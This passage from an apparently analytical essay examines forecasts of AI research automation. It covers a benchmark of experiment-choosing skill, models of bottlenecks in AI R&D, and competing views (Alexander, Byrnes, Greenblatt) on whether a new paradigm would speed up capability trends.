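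Even these modest speed-ups are overestimates, because they ignore the time people spend explaining tasks, checking results and fixing failures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) specifies that the 46% completion rate applies to tasks researchers delegated. Researchers presumably delegate tasks they expect agents to complete, so the rate may be lower for the tasks they keep.

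OpenAI's previous report, from September, had similar limits. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning was a small part of what agents did. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, adds that the success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

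### Measuring the choice of experiments

Planning may be what holds research back. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of planning, choosing experiments, separately from coding. In each of eight tasks, the model under test reads the problem and describes an experiment in words. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The cycle repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, or until 120 hours have passed.

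Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that solutions don't end up in training data, but they published a similar one. The published task is to choose the best 500 million tokens of text, out of about 5 billion in nine languages, for training a small language model. Every language counts equally in the final score, although the pool has over a billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu.

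Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding AI. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. If that expert took 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model took 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. This multiplier applies to the compute used for experiments, not to training compute. A multiplier of 2 means half the time on the same chip, which is different from the same time on half as many chips.

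Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide mainly because multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks, so gains were very uneven even within this one skill.

The choice of measure also changes the apparent speed of progress. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. One likely reason is that scores improve slowly late in a run, so a model that would finish slightly ahead of the expert can pass the expert's final score many hours earlier.

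Some features of the test probably make the models look more capable than they would be in real research. Every task comes with a clear score, which much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell to 49% and 40% of their usual values, although with so few tasks neither fall was statistically significant. In the best human runs, people first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

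None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a component new to the literature. The human submissions didn't either, so this may reflect the tasks more than the models. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. A larger budget might have raised the models' scores.

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer by comparing more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with the papers that researchers in four fields published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions those fields were taking but much worse at proposing the concrete approaches researchers went on to use. Anthropic tested whether models could pick which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers judged to be better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated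 77% for other researchers. Both tests measure agreement with people, so they would penalize an unusual idea that turned out to be right.

### From one skill to a forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn show how much a measurement of research taste can change a forecast. In the AI Futures Model, Daniel Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 imply that research taste doubles with about every 8-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The recent trend on TasteVal is a doubling every 4.6 points. Replacing 8 with 4.6 raises the chance that taste alone produces an accelerating takeoff from 51% to 88%, and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid 2030 to late 2028.

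They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes, among other things, that the parts of taste they didn't measure improve equally fast. If overall taste is instead the geometric mean of two skills, choosing experiments and choosing problems, and only the first improves, taste would double every 9.2 points. That is slower than Kokotajlo's original setting, so the same measurement would move the forecast later.

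A second calculation depends just as heavily on the work AI doesn't do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that progress would sustain itself if each extra ECI point raised research productivity by about 15%. It puts the recent figure at about 9%, excluding research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn find that adding TasteVal's trend would meet the condition across most of the plausible range if AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still goes to people, only the upper half of that range meets the condition, and none of it does once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

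The same figures show that a given training-compute multiplier can produce very different gains in productivity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an estimate that ten times the training compute adds about 15 ECI points. At TasteVal's recent rate, a 15-point gain would make a model about 9.5 times as efficient with experimental compute, compared with 1.9 times at the rate before December 2025.

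### Does the slowest task set the pace?

According to the bottleneck argument, research can advance only as fast as the essential work that AI can't do. Some of that work clearly remains. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it can't yet, based on early evidence from a benchmark called InnovationEval.

Tadepalli's model gives the size of the limit. Suppose AI does its share of the tasks in unlimited amounts, and people concentrate on the remaining share, h. Compared with research done entirely by people, output can rise by a factor of at most

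h^(−1/(1−σ)).

| Share of tasks only people can do | Limit if tasks can't replace one another (σ = 0) | Limit at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 370 |
| 5% | 20 | 2,200 |

A bottleneck guarantees a limit, but the limit may be too high to matter for many years. Its height depends strongly on σ, and there is little good evidence about σ's value. Tadepalli takes his central value from *GATE*. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labour and experimental compute replace each other, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes their attempt as inconclusive.

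Tom Davidson replies to the bottleneck argument that a company can move effort, reorganise its work and change its methods. The two-task example shows what each could achieve, starting from the uneven gain with ρ = −1, which only doubled output:

- **Moving effort.** If nearly all the staff move to the work that hasn't improved, output rises 3.9-fold. It can't rise more than fourfold, because the staff available for that work have only doubled.
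- **Reorganising work.** If the company redesigns its projects so that the slow work has a weight of one tenth instead of one half, output rises about tenfold.
- **Changing methods.** If new methods let the improved work stand in for some of the slow work, so that ρ rises to −0.2, output rises 15-fold.

TasteVal provides some evidence that methods can change in this way. Claude Opus 5 used its chip time more efficiently when it did more reasoning, so thinking can partly replace experiments. A version that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran was 1.38 times as efficient as the standard one, though the 95% interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no gain.

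Davidson's replies give good reason not to treat today's division of labour as permanent. They are weaker for a takeoff that lasts only a year or two, because reorganising a laboratory takes time. Moving effort can also help only up to a point, as the fourfold limit shows.

Tadepalli instead asks how fast the share of work that only people can do is shrinking. He calculates from METR's time horizons that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. At his central values, each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the limit set by people about 11-fold, while a twofold rise would be enough to keep progress accelerating. Even with σ at 0, the limit would rise about 2.5-fold.

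But the calculation assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. OpenAI's results fit this assumption poorly, because success depended heavily on the type of work. If models' time horizons for a few essential kinds of work lag far behind the average, the human-only share will stop shrinking sooner than Tadepalli's formula predicts.

### A paradigm that improves only the weakest ability

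Suppose the uneven gain has already made one kind of work 10,000 times as productive and left the other unchanged. A new paradigm then makes only one of the two 100 times as productive as it was. Whichever one it improves, the geometric mean of the two gains rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000.

| ρ | Output before | Output if the weak ability improves | Output if the strong ability improves |
|---|---|---|---|
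| −1 | 2.0 | 198 | 2.0 |
| −0.64 | 2.9 | 273 | 3.0 |
| −0.2 | 15 | 599 | 24 |
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,050 | 500,000 |

A forecast based on average gains would predict a tenfold rise in output in every case. When the two kinds of work are hard to substitute for each other, output actually rises close to 100-fold if the weak ability improves and hardly at all if the strong one does. The same forecast would earlier have greatly overestimated how much the first 10,000-fold gain would speed up research.

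Someone who forecast from the actual pace of research would avoid that first error but could still miss the jump. Years of rising benchmark scores would have had little effect on the pace, so the past pace wouldn't show how much output depended on one missing ability. After the jump, output would eventually level off. With ρ at −1, it can't exceed 20,000 however good the weak ability becomes, because the other kind of work is then the bottleneck.

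It is hard to know in advance which weakness matters most, and it may not be a missing skill. In Tadepalli's model, a software explosion sustains itself if the range of tasks AI can do and the amount of work it does per unit of compute both grow fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. If a new paradigm expanded the range of tasks as fast as needed but didn't make AI more efficient, that share would rise only to 56%, because a fixed stock of chips would have to cover more and more tasks. If it instead made efficiency grow fast enough in every simulation, without expanding the range of tasks any faster, the share would rise to about 85%. The simulations use widely varied inputs, and Tadepalli warns against reading these shares as probabilities.

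## Would the next paradigm continue the present trend?

A new paradigm would probably start close to the level language models had reached, because companies have little reason to switch to something worse. We have much less reason to expect it to improve at the same rate. After reasoning models arrived in 2024, AI capability rose about twice as fast on the main measures, and some researchers expect a far sharper change next time.

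### How long until the next advance?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander responds to people who think language models can never become AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) and who often conclude that AGI must be far away. He accepts their premise for the sake of argument but disputes the conclusion.

He estimates the wait for a new paradigm with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something t years old will last about t more years. The transformer was nine years old, so the next advance of that size should arrive in about nine more years. He also gives that advance a 25% chance of arriving within three years.

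Both figures follow from assuming that today falls at a random point in the gap between two advances. There is then a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of the gap, which would make the remaining wait at most a third of the time already gone. In general, if t years have passed, the chance of waiting more than r further years is

P(wait > r) = t / (t + r).

Alexander gives results for the transformer and for deep learning. The last row below applies the same formula to chain of thought, another landmark on his list.

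| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Chain of thought, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |

The answer depends heavily on which advance the forecaster thinks AGI needs. The formula also leaves a 25% chance that another transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years. There has been one wait that long. Nine years after the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, the next landmark on Alexander's list was still 34 years away. The formula would have given that outcome a 21% chance.

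The next big advance might also fail to supply whatever language models lack. If only half of such advances would supply it, the 25% chance falls to about one in eight. Alexander thinks the true wait is probably shorter than the formula gives, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI is starting to help them. The calculation is a good reason not to be sure that a new paradigm is decades away, but it's weak evidence that one will come soon.

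### Picking up where language models stop

Alexander's second argument is that the switch might hardly disturb the trend. He thinks companies won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with more compute. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out ideas they already have. Progress would then resume from where it stopped, "going at the same rate". He says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, and that the computers needed for that now exist.

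This argument is in tension with the first. If companies look for a new paradigm only when the old one stalls, the transformer's age is a poor guide to when they will switch. By this reasoning, a switch may not be close. Globaia reports that METR, in a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. METR's judgement covers only Anthropic and rests largely on evidence that the company has kept secret.

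Readers of Astral Codex Ten also doubted that companies are waiting. One pointed out that companies are racing each other and probably working on every available idea, but agreed that they would make a full effort only after scaling failed.

### Why a switch can look smooth

There is good reason to believe the claim about the starting point, because companies adopt a new design once it beats the old one on the measures they watch. If they switch as soon as that happens, the two designs score nearly the same on those measures and the recorded scores don't jump, even though the designs can differ greatly on everything else.

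In this invented example, a company watches one benchmark and ignores a second ability.

| Year | Old design, watched | New design, watched | Old design, ignored | New design, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 20 | 50 |
| 1 | 110 | 105 | 22 | 60 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 24 | 70 |
| 3 | 130 | 135 | 26 | 80 |

The company switches to the new design in year 2. Its best system's benchmark score goes from 100 to 110, 120 and 135, while its score on an ability the benchmark doesn't measure goes from 20 to 22, 70 and 80. Someone following only the benchmark would see a slight acceleration and miss the jump from 22 to 70.

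This selection argument supports only half of Alexander's claim. A design that was behind and is now ahead must have been improving faster as it caught up, so selection alone would make the trend steeper after the switch. For the long-run rate to stay the same, the old design has to slow down first and the new one has to improve at roughly the old one's earlier pace.

Switching is also expensive, so a company may wait until the new design is clearly ahead. If it does, its scores will jump visibly when it switches, even on the benchmark it watches.

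### What happened when reasoning models arrived

Reasoning models are the best-documented test, if they count as a new paradigm. Alexander lists chain of thought among the landmarks, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls the move to reasoning models a paradigm shift.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four capability measures and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On three of the measures (the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a combined maths score), the best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves also did well, so the growth rate is less certain than the acceleration.

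Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 index points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. When the first reasoning models came out in mid-September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a jump equal to nearly nine months of progress at the old pace. So the new models started fairly close to the old ones, as Alexander would expect, but then improved faster.

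The size of the speed-up depends on where the old trend begins. The 6-point figure is measured from GPT-4, which was so far ahead of its time that the progress after it looks slow. The earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. Its data went back to December 2021, and its old rate was about 8 points.

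The April 2024 date can't show whether the acceleration began before the first reasoning model, because the method required the two lines to meet. April was five months before that model, and the analysis's 90% interval for the date ended in August, which would suggest that something else caused the acceleration. But if the real pattern was a jump in September followed by faster growth, lines forced to meet would do so before September. The two separate lines in the September 2026 analysis, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed.

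The scores of the older models are more informative. The best non-reasoning score rose by about 3 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then by about 11 points a year until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. These rates are rough because each score is uncertain by several points, but they suggest that reasoning was not the only cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI notes that companies were also using more reinforcement learning and more computation at runtime by then.

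They also count against another part of Alexander's account. Companies adopted reasoning models while the older kind was still improving, possibly faster than before.

It is easy to see a change of slope in a short record when there is none. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its detection method on simulated histories with no acceleration, and the method falsely detected one 38% of the time. The case for a real acceleration is stronger now, because the faster trend has lasted for nearly two years and appears in more than one measure.

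### Did any ignored abilities jump?

The selection argument allows for large hidden gains in abilities that companies don't watch, but the evidence for 2024 mostly suggests otherwise. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on maths and programming, which companies deliberately trained for and in which a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, gives a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI says recent training has not focused on this kind of set-up. A single straight line fitted its results best, with no sign of acceleration.

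On this evidence, the shift improved the abilities companies were targeting, while at least one other ability stayed on its earlier trend. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration might not show up in its data. We also can't detect a jump in abilities that nobody tested in 2024.

One ability can improve sharply while the index rises smoothly. Between Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Opus 5 in July, the index rose from 155.0 to 161.6, almost exactly the pace of the recent trend. The score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games rose from 0.5% to 30.2% between the same two models, with the same harness. Both are language models that reason, so a jump like this doesn't require a new paradigm.

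### A design that looks useless until late

Steven Byrnes, who traced much of language models' past progress to a few one-time changes, expects the next paradigm to break the trend. In 2025 he argued that AGI will come from a design that learns as the human brain does, and that today's curves of performance against compute won't help predict how it performs. He thinks language models will never do some things that people can, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help. If he is right, there is no finite compute multiplier for such abilities, because no amount of compute would give them to a language model.

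His main evidence is the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He interprets these as one general learning algorithm repeated many times. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, and humans used the same basic brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which it evolved to do. He concludes that there is a fairly simple learning method nobody has found yet.

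He also gives some striking numbers:

- **Compute.** Training a human-level system from scratch might take one gaming graphics card. It would need less than a thousandth of the training compute that developers used for language models in 2022.
- **Research.** Going from the first clearly relevant results to superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, might take 0 to 30 person-years of work. He contrasts this with a well-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in which the same gap takes millions.
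- **Time.** The same step might take two years at most, and a single training run might cover all of it.

The last two estimates rely on a difference in how the systems learn. Language models start by imitating human text, which quickly gives them many human abilities but, in Byrnes's view, limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess and Go. For a long time, it would do worse than a language model at everything companies measure. But a method good enough to reach human level unaided could probably go well past it with little extra work.

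This is the most extreme form of the selection argument. The new design would stay below the old one on every measure that people track, then pull far ahead in a short time, so anyone following the trend in the best published scores would get almost no warning.

### Objections to Byrnes

Much of the case depends on language models having a ceiling, which Byrnes states as a belief without arguing for it. Readers replied that language models no longer learn only by imitation, because developers also reward them for correct answers. That reply has become stronger since 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 was solving open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't go beyond existing human knowledge. Those solutions are weaker evidence about whether language models can run a company, because a computer can't check each step of that work.

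The brain may also be poor evidence that intelligence has a simple core. One reader objected that Byrnes infers such a core from the brain even though it looks messier than any language model. Another thought the missing parts might lie outside the cortex, in which case AGI could be a language model with additions. A third pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer match it without clearly beating it, which might mean that most gains come from scale, whatever the design. Someone replied that those alternatives could all share the same flaw because they belong to the same general approach.

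A more concrete objection to the estimate of a single graphics card concerned memory. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each one corresponds roughly to a parameter of one byte, the system needs 100 terabytes of memory, thousands of times more than a gaming card has. The comparison is very loose, but the gap is large.

The evidence better supports Byrnes on continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. In July, the models failed to improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) interpreted as a sign that AI struggles with continual learning.

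Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether continual learning needs a new paradigm. One suspected the obstacle is economic, because companies release a new model every few months and a business whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again with each upgrade. Another imagined a system that learns 100 times more slowly than a person, which nobody would use because it would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task instead of 5 to 10. If that is right, continual learning could improve for years in research and then seem to arrive suddenly, once it became efficient enough to be worth buying.

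### One standard deviation per tenfold, or five?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research takes a position between the other two. In 2025 he gave about a 65% chance that language models would be the main route to AGI, or to full automation of AI research, if AGI arrives before 2035. He thinks that new technologies usually work badly before they work well, which makes progress more gradual, and that most things will first be achieved with a lot of compute. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top AI chips would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence within two weeks, before any larger group built powerful AI.

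He also counts the huge investment in AI as evidence against Byrnes's kind of scenario, because we would expect such investment on a gradual path, while a sudden breakthrough could come with or without it. He considers this a modest update of about 2 to 1, so someone who was 90% sure of a sudden breakthrough should drop to about 82%.

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute moves AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations within a human profession, and also makes it possible to run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median.

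The evidence comes from several comparisons, and they disagree:

| Comparison | Standard deviations per tenfold compute |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on exams | About 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and maths contests | About 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, a Go program | 2 to 4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |

The brain estimate starts from the finding that people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average, or about 12% larger, score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A brain ten times as large would be about 20 such steps away, which gives an IQ gain of 6 standard deviations. If tenfold compute allows a network only about three times as large, because the rest goes to more data, the gain falls to 3. Both estimates extrapolate a weak correlation far beyond the size of any human brain. Even the exam results vary widely, with GPT-4 gaining 0.5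 standard deviations on the SAT and 1.9 on a calculus exam.

Greenblatt finds it easy to imagine the return rising to 4 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute by the time AI reaches human level. Redwood Research estimates that effective compute has recently grown about 15-fold a year. At that pace, with a return of 1.2 standard deviations, going from the median professional to the best of two million would take about three and a half years. With a return of 5 standard deviations, it would take about ten months, or less if AI has already sped up research. A system could therefore pass through the whole human range quickly without a sudden improvement in its algorithms.

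He treats a jump as a separate risk. He gives about a 10% chance that a new idea or paradigm produces at least two years' worth of progress at once before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% for the longer period before AI far surpasses people. Reasoning models fell well short of such a jump. They arrived with a gain of under 5 points on Epoch AI's index, while two years of progress at the earlier pace was worth about 13.

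Greenblatt translates two years of progress into perhaps 400 times the effective compute, but adds that the figure may be meaningless if current methods have built-in limits. In that case, a language model trained with 400 times the compute might still lack the new system's abilities. Even without such limits, the conversion is hard because the multiplier can change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was equivalent to about 77 times the compute at the scale of 2017 and 352 times at the scale of 2023. An advance as large as the transformer, the kind Alexander's calculation is about, might therefore not count as a 400-fold jump when it first appeared.

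### What would tell the three apart

The three positions make different predictions about events that people could observe before the outcome is clear.

| | Alexander | Byrnes | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | Language models stall, and companies then look for alternatives | Language models level off below AGI | Language models may well automate AI research first |
| Early versions of the new design | Ideas that companies already have but aren't pursuing | Small experiments that look unimportant | Weak but visible systems, probably using a lot of compute |
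| Capability trend at the switch | A pause of a few months, then the old rate | Little warning, then superintelligence within about two years | Usually gradual, with some chance of a large jump |
| Compute needed | As much as the largest companies have | Possibly one graphics card | Large at first, falling later |

A stall followed by a return to the old rate would favour Alexander, since neither of the others predicts it. There was no clear stall by the end of August 2026. Claude Fable 5 set the last record on the index in June, at 162.5. The trend value for late August was 165.0, but 162.5 was still inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval, and leading scores have gone a few months without much change before. The same trend projects about 168 for mid-November, with an interval of 164 to 174.

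A result inside that range would be almost no evidence for or against Byrnes's prediction, because he expects the index to look normal until very late. Testing his prediction requires measuring designs that are still worse than language models. The most useful evidence would be how fast a small system improves with practice on a task that language models learn badly, and whether that rate rises steeply as the system grows.
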